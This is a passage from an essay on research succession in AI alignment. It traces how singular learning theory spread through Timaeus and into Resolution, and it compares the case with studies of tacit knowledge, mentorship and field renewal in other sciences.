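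Some of the organisers had begun planning Timaeus in June and launched it that October. Jesse Hoogland and Stan van Wingerden had master's degrees in theoretical physics from Amsterdam. Hoogland had co-founded a health-tech start-up, and van Wingerden had been chief technology officer of a trading firm. The third member of the core team, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, was a doctoral student who handled strategy and outreach. Murfet directed the research while keeping his university job.

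In the comments on the launch post, Murfet wrote that he had plenty of experience supervising students and running an academic group, but that building a scientific institution was "a next-level problem". He asked readers to put him in touch with people who had done it. Three colleagues shared the fundraising, hiring and events with him, so he had much more time for research and students than a founder who had to do everything.

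MATS contributed to this indirectly. It gave SLT an organiser and some well-connected supporters, although it had not taught Hoogland the theory in a dedicated stream. Hoogland had been a fellow there under Evan Hubinger, who was not an SLT researcher. Hubinger then advised Timaeus. He and Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, were two of the four main donors behind Timaeus's first grant, $142,000 through Manifund, the website where Kosoy's request later raised nothing.

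### What a newcomer could measure

The learning coefficient, the central quantity in SLT, describes how quickly the set of good parameter settings shrinks as you demand a lower loss. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) illustrates it with a model that has two parameters, u and v, and a loss of (u + v)².

Every point on the line v = −u has a loss of zero. Suppose both parameters range from −1 to 1. The settings with a loss below 0.01 then form a strip around the line, and the strip has an area of 0.39. For a loss below 0.0001, the strip's area is about 0.04. Making the limit 100 times smaller makes the area about 10 times smaller. Since 10 is 100 to the power of ½, the learning coefficient is ½.

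If the loss is instead u² + v², only one point has zero loss, and the good settings form a disc around it. Making the loss limit 100 times smaller also makes the disc's area 100 times smaller, so the coefficient is 1. Both models have two parameters, but the data determine only one combination of them in the first model. Each direction in which the loss rises with the square of the distance adds ½ to the coefficient, each in which it rises with the fourth power adds ¼, and each in which it stays constant adds nothing.

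Nobody can measure such an area directly in a network with millions of parameters. In 2023, Edmund Lau and others in and around Murfet's group published a practical way to estimate the coefficient near a trained network's weights, hence the "local" in "local learning coefficient". From those weights, you continue with something like ordinary training, but add random noise and a gentle pull back to the starting point at each step. Then you multiply the average rise in loss by a number that sets how strongly the process favours low loss. If that number is 100, the loss in the first example rises by about 0.005, which gives 100 × 0.005 = 0.5. In the second it rises by about 0.01, which gives 1.

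Anyone who can train a network can therefore try this. Timaeus found that a few hundred samples were often enough, even for large models. A newcomer can save copies of a network during training, estimate the coefficient for each and look for jumps. They need to understand roughly what it means, but they don't have to follow Watanabe's proofs.

People started working on singular learning theory quickly. By the time Timaeus launched, Nina Rimsky and Dmitry Vaintrob had posted an experiment on networks that learn clock arithmetic, and Murfet was citing it as evidence. Within four months, Timaeus had published a software package with notebooks for beginners. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking* later used the released code to study why some networks suddenly generalise long after memorising their training data.

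The early experiments also changed the agenda. Timaeus had set out to test whether structure in neural networks forms in phase transitions, abrupt changes like water freezing. A commenter on the launch post asked whether anyone had shown that these happen in networks larger than toy examples. A sudden drop in the loss can have other causes. Murfet distinguished two meanings of "phase transition" and agreed that the stricter one wasn't yet established in realistic networks. Four months later, the team had found hidden stages of learning in two small transformers, the kind of network behind language models. But some weren't quick, so the team began to call them "developmental stages", as biologists do.

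In SLT, a research assistant could help settle a point about the founder's plan by running the experiment. By contrast, Matolcsi's criticism of infra-Bayesianism took a mathematician several months with Kosoy to develop and ended with an open question.

### From assistant to lead author

In February 2024, Timaeus had six people: the core team of three, two research assistants and a research lead. It most needed senior researchers who could set research directions and lead projects. The agenda therefore had people to do the work but few who could take over from Murfet.

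Several of the people around Timaeus have since become lead authors. The table gives one paper for each of them.

| Person | Role in 2023 or early 2024 | Later paper as lead author | Was Murfet or Hoogland a coauthor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jesse Hoogland | Co-wrote an explainer of Lau's method | 2024, stages of learning in transformers | Murfet |
| Zach Furman | Independent researcher, then research assistant | 2024, estimating the coefficient in larger networks | Neither |
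| Liam Carroll | Wrote the explainer sequence | 2025, networks that generalise and then memorise | Both |
| George Wang | Research assistant | 2025, how parts of a language model specialise | Both |
| Garrett Baker | Wrote a forum post about hopes for SLT | 2025, susceptibilities | Both |
| Rumi Salazar | Independent researcher | 2026, Turing machines (joint first author) | Murfet |

Baker is the closest example here of a reader who became a researcher. The forum post appeared within days of Timaeus's launch, and two years later Baker was lead author on the paper that introduced susceptibilities to the study of neural networks. A susceptibility measures how a network, or one part of it, would respond to a small change in the training data. Much of the SLT work published in 2026 uses this idea. But reading was only the first step, since Baker wrote the paper with Wang, Hoogland and Murfet.

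Carroll went from explaining the theory to testing it. His 2025 paper studies transformers that see a few examples of a numerical rule and predict the next value. A transformer memorises the rules if its training data contain only a few, while one trained on many rules learns a general method. With an intermediate number of rules, the transformer learns the general method first and later switches to memorising.

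SLT offers an explanation for this reversal. An ideal Bayesian learner with n examples favours the solution with the lowest value of roughly n × loss + λ × log n, where λ is the learning coefficient, a measure of complexity. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the general method has a loss of 0.11 and a coefficient of 10, while memorising has a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 50. The learner favours the general method up to about 43,000 examples and memorising after that, when the small difference in loss outweighs the difference in complexity. Real networks don't learn in quite this way, and part of the agenda is to find out how closely they follow the theory.

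Wang's path looks more like an apprenticeship. Wang started as a research assistant, led the 2025 paper on specialisation, and then wrote *Patterning* (2026) with Murfet alone. Susceptibilities describe how a change in the data would affect the network, and *Patterning* uses them in reverse to find the change in the data that would produce a desired structure. The two of them and a third coauthor applied this to a model with 9 billion parameters in *Patterning in Practice* (2026). Like Appel, Wang has clearly become a strong researcher but has done the main work with the founder.

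Timaeus also took on fellows through MATS. Fellows in Murfet and Hoogland's stream meet with both mentors as a group every week, and individually with at least one of them every other week. That isn't much more mentoring than Kosoy has offered, but a fellow usually works in a team with two to four other people and can arrange to debug code with others at Timaeus. Applicants don't need to know SLT already. Those who pass the first round do some background reading, whereas Kosoy's applicants have to solve mathematical problems. The mentors suggest several projects and the fellow picks one, so a first project in this stream isn't much evidence of independence either.

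### Papers without Murfet or Hoogland

Furman and Lau published their paper in 2024 without Murfet or Hoogland. They estimated the learning coefficient in simplified networks with up to 100 million parameters, where they could check the estimates against exact values from theory. This was a necessary test of the existing method, and Murfet may well have suggested it. In 2025 Einar and Jasmina Urdshals published a paper by themselves, in which they found that transformers that sort lists also learn in stages.

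The most convincing example is a more recent paper, *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, in which Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) extended the idea from language models to physics. They trained a transformer on partly filled 16-by-16 grids in which filled cells form a connected path from bottom to top. The network generates each grid one cell at a time, so at some points it must fill the next cell or break the last possible path.

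The susceptibilities at these critical cells suggested that grids with fewer filled cells would make the rule about paths easier to learn. To test this, the group retrained the network on different mixtures of grids. The network learned to make connected paths faster when the data contained more sparse grids and slower when it contained more dense ones. In a second experiment, a network learned to simulate particles falling in a box, and one of the susceptibilities changed sign at about the time the network learned to handle collisions.

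Rohan Hitchcock did this work at the University of Melbourne and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, with coauthors from both. He had written a paper with Hoogland in 2025 on checking the sampling methods. The new paper still relies on Baker's framework, but its application to grids and colliding particles probably came from Hitchcock and the CSIRO group. The paper passes the tests for independence better than any other work by people close to Timaeus, and it is recent, so Hitchcock is a good candidate for successor. He has since moved to the organisation where Murfet works, which will make his later papers harder to judge.

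Researchers with no obvious connection to Murfet have also begun to test the agenda. Ji and colleagues, at the University of California, Los Angeles, asked whether SLT picks out the same parts of a network as ordinary interpretability, in which researchers remove a component and see how the network's behavior changes. They studied how a language model with a billion parameters learns to match brackets, measuring 144 components at 154 points in training.

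The two approaches partly agreed. When a component became more important to the task, the loss around its parameters usually became steeper too, with a median correlation of 0.51. But much of this was a trend shared by the whole model, and measuring steepness does not require SLT. The researchers also found that the standard settings for estimating the coefficient move each weight by several times its own size and change the model's predictions, which would mean the estimate no longer describes the neighbourhood of the trained network. Settings strict enough to prevent this produced estimates with almost no information about the network.

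In its review of 2024, Timaeus had said that scaling its methods to billions of parameters removed its main concerns about tractability. Ji and colleagues instead question what the resulting numbers mean. An agenda can evidently gain a large team before anyone resolves such a question about its main tool. But the criticism also shows how easily others can now work on SLT. The UCLA group needed the published papers and a public model, and there is no sign that it needed Murfet's help.

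Other researchers have noticed the community too. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes it as one of several groups seeking a basic mechanics of learning, with different tools from the others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, has a section on the local learning coefficient. If Murfet and everyone who has worked with him stopped, SLT would continue as mathematics and as a method, but its use in alignment would be less secure because most of the people who have worked on that are his colleagues.

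### From Timaeus to Resolution

Murfet gave up his tenured post in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus full-time. By then it had eight people and about $2.5 million for the year. Its growth between launch and April 2026 was steady rather than sudden:

| Date | People | Money or pay |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Four | About $142,000 to start |
| February 2024 | Six | Pay well below the usual rates in AI safety; funded until October |
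| February 2025 | Eight, soon up to 12 | About $2.5 million for 2025; new jobs at $70,000 to $140,000 |
| April 2026 | About 20 | New jobs at $80,000 to $200,000 |

On 10 June 2026, *Sequent*, by Geoffrey Irving, Alex HT and colleagues, announced a non-profit of the same name that would work on several approaches to alignment at once. Irving had been chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, and two of the other founders, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, came from its alignment team. The other four, Murfet, Hoogland, van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi, came from Timaeus. Two weeks later the founders renamed it Resolution because, as *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* explains, a friend had launched a company called Sequent about a month before them.

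Timaeus lost its research director, executive director and director of engineering to the new organisation, and Resolution said that other Timaeus researchers were joining too. Clark (2026) described this in *Import AI 461* as the two groups joining forces, and it looks more like a merger than a walkout. The founders didn't say how many of the roughly 20 staff would move, or whether Timaeus would remain a separate organisation.

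The SLT work moved with them. Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026) did most of the research for *Interpretability for Turing Machines* while three of the four authors were at Timaeus, and those three now list Resolution as their affiliation. The four applied susceptibilities to simple computing machines whose inner workings they already knew. Among 38,019 machines that correctly classified a set of test strings, the measurements separated those that sent accepted and rejected strings through different internal states from those that mixed the two. ARIA, which has also funded CORAL, paid for the project.

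*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) proves that the learning coefficient appears in an upper limit on how many bits Solomonoff induction, the prediction method inside AIXI, needs to encode a set of data. This is theory without an experiment, so SLT's researchers have continued some work like the LTA's alongside the measurements.

SLT is now one of several research areas at Resolution, a much richer organisation. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $108 million is the base amount and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The funder's chief executive called the grant "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). At CORAL's cost of $200,000 per researcher per year, the base amount would pay for 540 years of one researcher's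 work, though Resolution will spend much of it on computing. Coefficient Giving is the only funder so far, so SLT's researchers have plenty of money but still depend on one source.

Resolution gives its research directors a lot of freedom over what their teams study and whom they hire. If Murfet left, Resolution would have the money and a reason to look for a new head of the SLT work. Nobody would have to do that for the LTA if Kosoy left CORAL. A new director might prefer another subject, though, and Resolution has other subjects it could pursue instead. Its agent foundations team includes Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant. Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* lists infra-Bayesianism among the research the team wants to build on, although neither Kosoy nor Appel is a member.

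It has probably become harder for beginners to join. Murfet no longer has a university post in which to supervise master's students like Carroll, and Resolution has no current plans to train people who need a lot of mentoring, though its agent foundations team hopes to take interns later. Timaeus was still looking for some less experienced staff in 2026, but it wrote that AI assistants already ran experiments and wrote code, and that the hard part was checking their work, which it compared to supervising graduate students. Beginners may now need to show that they can evaluate experiments, whereas in 2023 running a good one could have been enough to join.

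### Which explanation fits?

Watanabe's first book came out 14 years before Timaeus, and for most of that time nobody in alignment did much with it, so a good textbook can't explain the timing. But the book let Murfet, who was already a professional mathematician in the right field and apparently never studied under Watanabe, learn a finished theory and develop it in a new direction. In that sense, Watanabe gained an independent researcher through his writing. The LTA has never had a book like that, and its founders have revised their notation and proofs along the way.

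The evidence for university supervision is better. According to Timaeus, its first two listed papers were mostly or entirely complete before it launched, and both came largely from Murfet's circle in Melbourne. Carroll's explainers and the method that made experiments possible also came from that circle. A university also lets a student spend a year or more on a theory without the founder having to raise a salary, and the student still gets a degree if the theory turns out to be wrong. Kosoy, a doctoral student herself, could not offer this. However, most of the later lead authors in the table did not start out as Murfet's students, so supervision mainly explains how the team began.

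Experiments probably made it possible for these other people to join. Furman and Wang could contribute before they had mastered algebraic geometry, and they could quickly see from their results whether they were on the right track. Many MATS fellows were also working on interpretability, and SLT could offer them a new tool for questions they already had, whereas the LTA would have required them to work on different questions.

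Salaries matter more for keeping people than for attracting the first ones. Timaeus's initial funding was about $36,000 for each of four people, and its staff were still accepting low pay in early 2024. It could later offer proper jobs, and it also shares the cost of Carroll's post at the Gradient Institute. After two years on the LTA and a course of his own, Szucs has no publicly known post of this kind. If Timaeus's first grant had run out in October 2024 with nothing to replace it, Furman, Wang and Baker might have left SLT before most of their papers appeared.

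The hardest explanation to test is that SLT had several committed people from the start. Murfet, Hoogland, van Wingerden and Gietelink Oldenziel could divide up research, fundraising, software and outreach, and the agenda could have survived the loss of any one of Murfet's three collaborators. But Hoogland and van Wingerden may have joined because SLT already had a theory, a senior mathematician and a promising method, in which case their commitment was partly a result of its early success.

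Most likely, Murfet's students produced the method, the organisers brought in people who could use it, and salaries kept them there. These all happened within about two years, so we can't tell from this one case which of them an agenda could do without. The LTA may soon provide a partial test, because Rapoport's group built the first working infra-Bayesian agent in 2026. If experiments matter most, more newcomers should start publishing on infra-Bayesianism in the next two years, even if CORAL doesn't grow. If they don't, the LTA probably needs someone who has students, as Murfet did, or time, as Hoogland did, more than it needs something to measure.

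## What do other sciences show about passing on a specialty?

Murfet seems to have learned SLT from Watanabe's books without studying under him. That seems rare. In the cases that historians and sociologists of science have followed most closely, people usually learned a new technique from somebody who already used it, even when instructions were in print.

The usual explanation is tacit knowledge. The sociologist Harry Collins (2001) credits the idea to the physical chemist Michael Polanyi, who thought that people know more than they can tell. For example, cyclists balance by steering in ways that few of them could describe. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) used school algebra as an example. A teacher can tell pupils to change a term's sign when they move it to the other side of an equation, but pupils also have to know that x means the same thing in chalk as in ink, and that it may stand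 for a different number in the next problem. Nobody could list every rule of this kind, so even pure mathematics depends on knowledge that textbooks leave out.

### A laser that nobody built from papers alone

Collins's 1974 study followed seven British laboratories that had built, or were building, a new type of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. The laser was small and fairly cheap, and someone who had already made one could build the simpler version in a few days. Success was easy to recognise because the laser either worked or didn't.

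Nobody Collins spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone, though several people had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all been in touch with one that already had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or staff exchanges. Four of the twelve transfers of know-how that Collins mapped involved somebody spending a period at the other laboratory.

Contact didn't guarantee success either. First attempts after a visit often failed, and the visitors had to go back or phone with more questions, partly because the experts didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes and got the impression that it had to machine them very precisely. It couldn't, and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Another British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American group built one with lengths of aluminium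 banister rail.

Two people told Collins that they had tried and failed to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser. Anyone who commissions explainers runs a similar risk. Several people who wrote introductions to infra-Bayesianism had published no research on it, so they may have passed on the definitions without the experience of using them.

Some of the knowledge was missing because the laboratories were competing, not because it was tacit. Scientists would answer a visitor's questions but volunteer nothing, and early papers served mainly to establish who had been first. A later article included scale drawings and part numbers, although one group that decided to follow it still began by phoning the authors. Kosoy and Appel want readers to succeed, so the laser study probably understates how useful good writing would be for them. Collins also picked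 an experimental technique because its tacit side would be easy to see. Theorists in other studies had reported getting little from informal contact, but he suspected that they hadn't noticed what they picked up.

### How Feynman diagrams spread

A case from theoretical physics supports his suspicion. In *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams*, the historian Kaiser traced how physicists learned to use the line drawings that Richard Feynman introduced in 1948. Each part of a diagram stands for part of a formula, which helps physicists keep track of calculations that could otherwise run to hundreds of terms. Using the diagrams takes only pen and paper, but the theorists at Feynman's first presentation couldn't follow it. Even the eminent physicist Hans Bethe repeatedly asked Feynman for coaching.

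Freeman Dyson soon became an excellent explainer of the diagrams. He had spent months talking to Feynman, including on a drive across the United States, and published step-by-step rules for drawing the diagrams and turning them into mathematics. His articles came out months before Feynman's. Dyson also taught the eleven other young theorists at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. They spent much of the autumn of 1948 sharing a single office because their building wasn't ready. The Princeton postdocs then took teaching jobs around the country and trained their own students.

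Between 1949 and 1954, these postdocs and the people they taught submitted more than four-fifths of the papers that used the diagrams in the main American physics journal. The papers had 114 authors. Most had learned from Dyson or from somebody he had trained, and all but two of the rest had dealt directly with Feynman, so at most two could have learned from print alone.

Whole departments that had no contact with this network ignored the diagrams for years. One of the first physicists Dyson persuaded to use them advised a University of Pennsylvania student to change thesis topic or leave graduate school, because nobody at Penn could teach the method. Soviet physicists began to catch up only after face-to-face workshops with Americans resumed in the mid-1950s.

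Selection may explain part of this, since ambitious young physicists tried to get to Princeton and might have mastered Dyson's articles even if they had gone elsewhere. But the articles were available to everyone, and selection alone is unlikely to explain why only two authors were possibly self-taught. For a founder, this is better evidence than the laser study that a theory with good explainers can still need personal teaching. Kaiser also found that more than 80 percent of the authors were still in training when they began, and that older physicists rarely took up the method. Murfet was unusual because he was already an established mathematician and because he learned from books.

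Some of the people who learned Feynman's diagrams used them for work other than his. He had developed them for electrons and light, but more than half of the papers applied them to nuclear physics, where he had warned Enrico Fermi not to believe the results. By the early 1960s, a group at Berkeley was trying to use the diagrams to replace the theory they came from. Infra-Bayesianism could likewise spread as a tool for other people's problems without anybody taking up the rest of the LTA. The agent that Rapoport's group built may be an early example of this.

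### Thurston's two fields

People also need a reason to enter a field. In his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the mathematician William Thurston recalled driving people away from his first subject, foliations, which divide a space into layers like the pages of a closed book. The subject was popular when he started, and he quickly proved several dramatic theorems. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising each other to stay away because Thurston was "cleaning it out". Graduate students stopped choosing the subject, and he soon moved on himself. He believed plenty of interesting and approachable questions remained.

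Thurston gave two explanations. His papers assumed background that newcomers to a young field didn't share, so the key proofs were hard to learn. He had also thought that other mathematicians wanted answers, when they mostly wanted to understand the subject for themselves and get credit for proving things.

William Thurston changed his approach when he began to study three-dimensional spaces. He conjectured that all of them could be cut into pieces with standard geometries, and proved it for an important class. But he put most of his effort into teaching people how he thought. He sent out course notes every couple of months to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, and some groups told him they had spent three weeks on the details of a single section. At a workshop in 1980, he could explain some parts of the proof to topologists in two minutes but needed an hour with analysts, and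 the reverse was true of other parts. He was also slow to publish proofs of everything he could prove, which left theorems for others.

This field thrived. Thurston had written that the general proof was unlikely to be an extension of his own, and Grigori Perelman proved the full conjecture in 2002 and 2003 by a very different route.

This is only Thurston's account of his own career, and he had something to defend. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised speculative mathematics and used his conjecture as an example. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that readers often forget this context. In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn complained that he had steered the discussion away from honest advertising of results and the need for written proofs. His fame probably helped the second field too. He had won a major prize in 1976 for his work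 on foliations, according to *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019), so people had good reason to read his notes.

His point about credit still seems right, and *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (2023) draws a related lesson from the story, that mathematicians choose problems partly by whether they will have an audience. Kosoy's lists of open problems give newcomers something to prove, though a fellow who writes up one of her old ideas gets less credit than one who proves a new theorem. A founder who used an AI model to solve the problems on such a list could easily drive newcomers away, as Thurston did in foliations.

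Thurston added that mentors who want to hand over a research direction have to "really let go" and stop thinking very hard about it. He had become somewhat disengaged from his second field as others developed it. This would be hard for the LTA, which has only three full-time researchers and would lose a third of its workforce if one stepped back to make room.

### Do protégés do better when they leave?

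Studies of many careers give some idea of how much a mentor matters. *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) covers 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, who published about 1.17 million papers between 1960 and 2017. The main difficulty was separating the effect of mentorship from selection, because good mentors attract good students.

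They dealt with it by matching mentors who would later win a scientific prize with mentors who wouldn't. Up to the year of the prize, the two groups looked the same on 11 measures, including citations, number of students and university rank. Students who graduated before the prize couldn't have chosen their mentor because of it, so both groups should have attracted equally talented students.

In the raw data, students of future prizewinners were 5.2 times as likely to win a prize as students of the matched mentors. After adjustment for other differences, they were 2.1 times as likely to win a prize and 1.4 times as likely to be elected to the US National Academy of Sciences. Ma and colleagues suggest that these mentors passed on tacit knowledge, such as how to choose a problem, but they didn't measure it.

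The advantage also took about ten years after graduation to appear. Until then, the matched mentors' students had the better records, with 37 citations a year against 28. A funder who compared the mentors five years after graduation would have backed the wrong group. Surveys of alignment fellows a few months after a programme could be similarly misleading.

The result that matters most for succession is that protégés were more successful when they studied different topics from their mentor and wrote only a small share of their papers with the mentor. Ma and colleagues report that going from no joint papers to only joint papers lowers the log odds of a prize by 1.5, which would reduce a 5 percent chance to about 1 percent. The coefficients in their regression table are about twice as large, which would imply a drop to roughly 0.3 percent, so the size of the effect is unclear.

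I trust this finding less than the one about mentors, because the study matched the mentors but didn't match protégés who stayed to similar ones who left. The best protégés may leave because they have better ideas of their own, and prize committees may favour new topics. Some of the pattern could also be automatic, since a scientist who publishes little after a PhD will have written most of their papers with their supervisor.

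Later work also suggests that independence starts during the PhD. *Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?* (2022) sorted researchers by how independent they were after graduating. The most independent group had written 49 percent of their PhD-period papers with their advisor, compared with 61 and 69 percent in the other two groups. This difference could reflect the student's character or the advisor's willingness to let the student work independently.

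Having more than one mentor may help. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, studied 18,856 biomedical researchers and found that those who combined the ideas of their graduate and postdoctoral mentors did better. Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, used a measure closer to succession, the number of PhD students a scientist went on to supervise. Among more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and nearby fields, those who had several supervisors themselves supervised more students than those who had one. But having supervisors from different specialties raised the chances both of training many students and of training none. These findings give some support to finding a second collaborator for a founder's coauthor, though working with someone else could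 also give the coauthor a reason to leave.

### When good mentoring works against succession

If Ma and colleagues are right, a mentor can do an excellent job and end up with no successor. *The independence paradox in scientific careers* (2024) mentions the anatomist Giuseppe Levi, whose students built on his work, moved into separate fields and became better known than he was. Three of them won Nobel prizes. A founder who urges a talented protégé to stay can have a conflict of interest, because staying may mean a less successful career and the founder may also be the protégé's career adviser. The protégé can reasonably want a second opinion from someone who gains nothing if they stay.

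The conflict is only partial, because changing topic doesn't always mean leaving the agenda. Someone who learned infra-Bayesianism from Kosoy and applied it to economics would probably count as having changed topic in a study like this, but could still be her successor. Ma and colleagues measured prizes, academy membership and citations, not whether the mentor's line of research survived. A protégé who kept a small field alive for thirty years might score poorly on all three measures.

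### Can outsiders take over?

A field may not need its founder's protégés. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still doing research. It compared 3,076 narrow subfields in which they had worked with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive. The two sets had followed similar paths before the deaths, which makes it more likely that the deaths caused the later differences.

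The dead scientists' former coauthors published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the affected subfields than the comparison predicted, while everyone else published 8.6 percent more. Overall output rose by about 5 percent, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They were also unusually successful, and their number of papers that ended up among the most cited 1 percent rose by about 38 percent. They worked on the subfield's central questions but mostly drew on ideas from elsewhere, and the growth was larger among papers that didn't cite the dead scientist. The scientists who died had rarely controlled funding or journals, so outsiders had probably stayed away because they didn't want to compete with someone so prominent.

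This is encouraging for a founder who mainly wants AI to be safe. An outsider who solves the agenda's problem with different mathematics has done what the founder hoped for. This may even be a reason not to train a loyal successor. Outsiders seemed to enter less readily where a star's collaborators were a close-knit group or held influential positions, although these differences were mostly too uncertain to rely on.

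However, the new arrivals didn't publish more in total. They moved from other subfields, so science as a whole gained new directions but not more papers. They also joined a busy subfield, where the star's coauthors wrote only about 11 percent of the papers that weren't the star's own. If coauthors wrote 11 of 100 such papers and everyone else wrote 89, the fall in coauthors' output and the rise in everyone else's would give about 9 and 97, or roughly 105 after rounding. If coauthors instead wrote 89 of the 100, as they might in a niche agenda, the same effects would give about 71 and 12, a fall of 17 percent. These totals exclude the founder's own papers, which stop completely.

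Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with very small teams, such as pure mathematics, so the second calculation is only an illustration. They think outsiders might enter such fields more easily. But outsiders must first know a field exists and think it worth entering, and many people who were curious about infra-Bayesianism gave up reading about it.

### Alignment agendas are younger, smaller and less secure

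The need for personal teaching probably carries over best, because it appeared in both experimental and theoretical physics. Pure mathematics requires no equipment, and a careful reader can check a proof line by line. Thurston had the impression that written documents come closer to conveying the life of a field in algebraic subjects than in geometry, where people think in pictures they can't easily draw. Infra-Bayesianism has precise written definitions, which should help. But a reader can check every proof and still miss something, without a clear sign of it like a laser that fails to fire.

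Passing on a specialty may be harder at a distance. Uzzi told Kellogg Insight during the COVID-19 pandemic that mentors pass on tacit knowledge best face to face, and he worried about the effect of remote work. Kosoy's cancelled summer programme would have relied mostly on video calls, whereas Dyson's colleagues shared an office for much of a semester.

The size of a field matters too. Collins later argued that much tacit knowledge belongs to a community rather than to individuals, according to Taber's (2013) review of his book. A large field can lose a good teacher and still have many people who know how things are done. In a niche agenda, one person's departure could remove knowledge that nobody else has, and the agenda may be too young for anyone to have worked out what a textbook should cover.

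The biggest difference is probably jobs. Dyson's trainees became university teachers with students, salaries and wide freedom to choose their problems, so each could train others. The scientists in the large studies of mentoring also mostly worked in universities, and could leave a mentor's topic without leaving research. Someone who learns the LTA can apply for few such posts. If they take a job testing language models instead, the career studies would suggest that this independence is good for them, but they may have left because nobody would pay them to stay.
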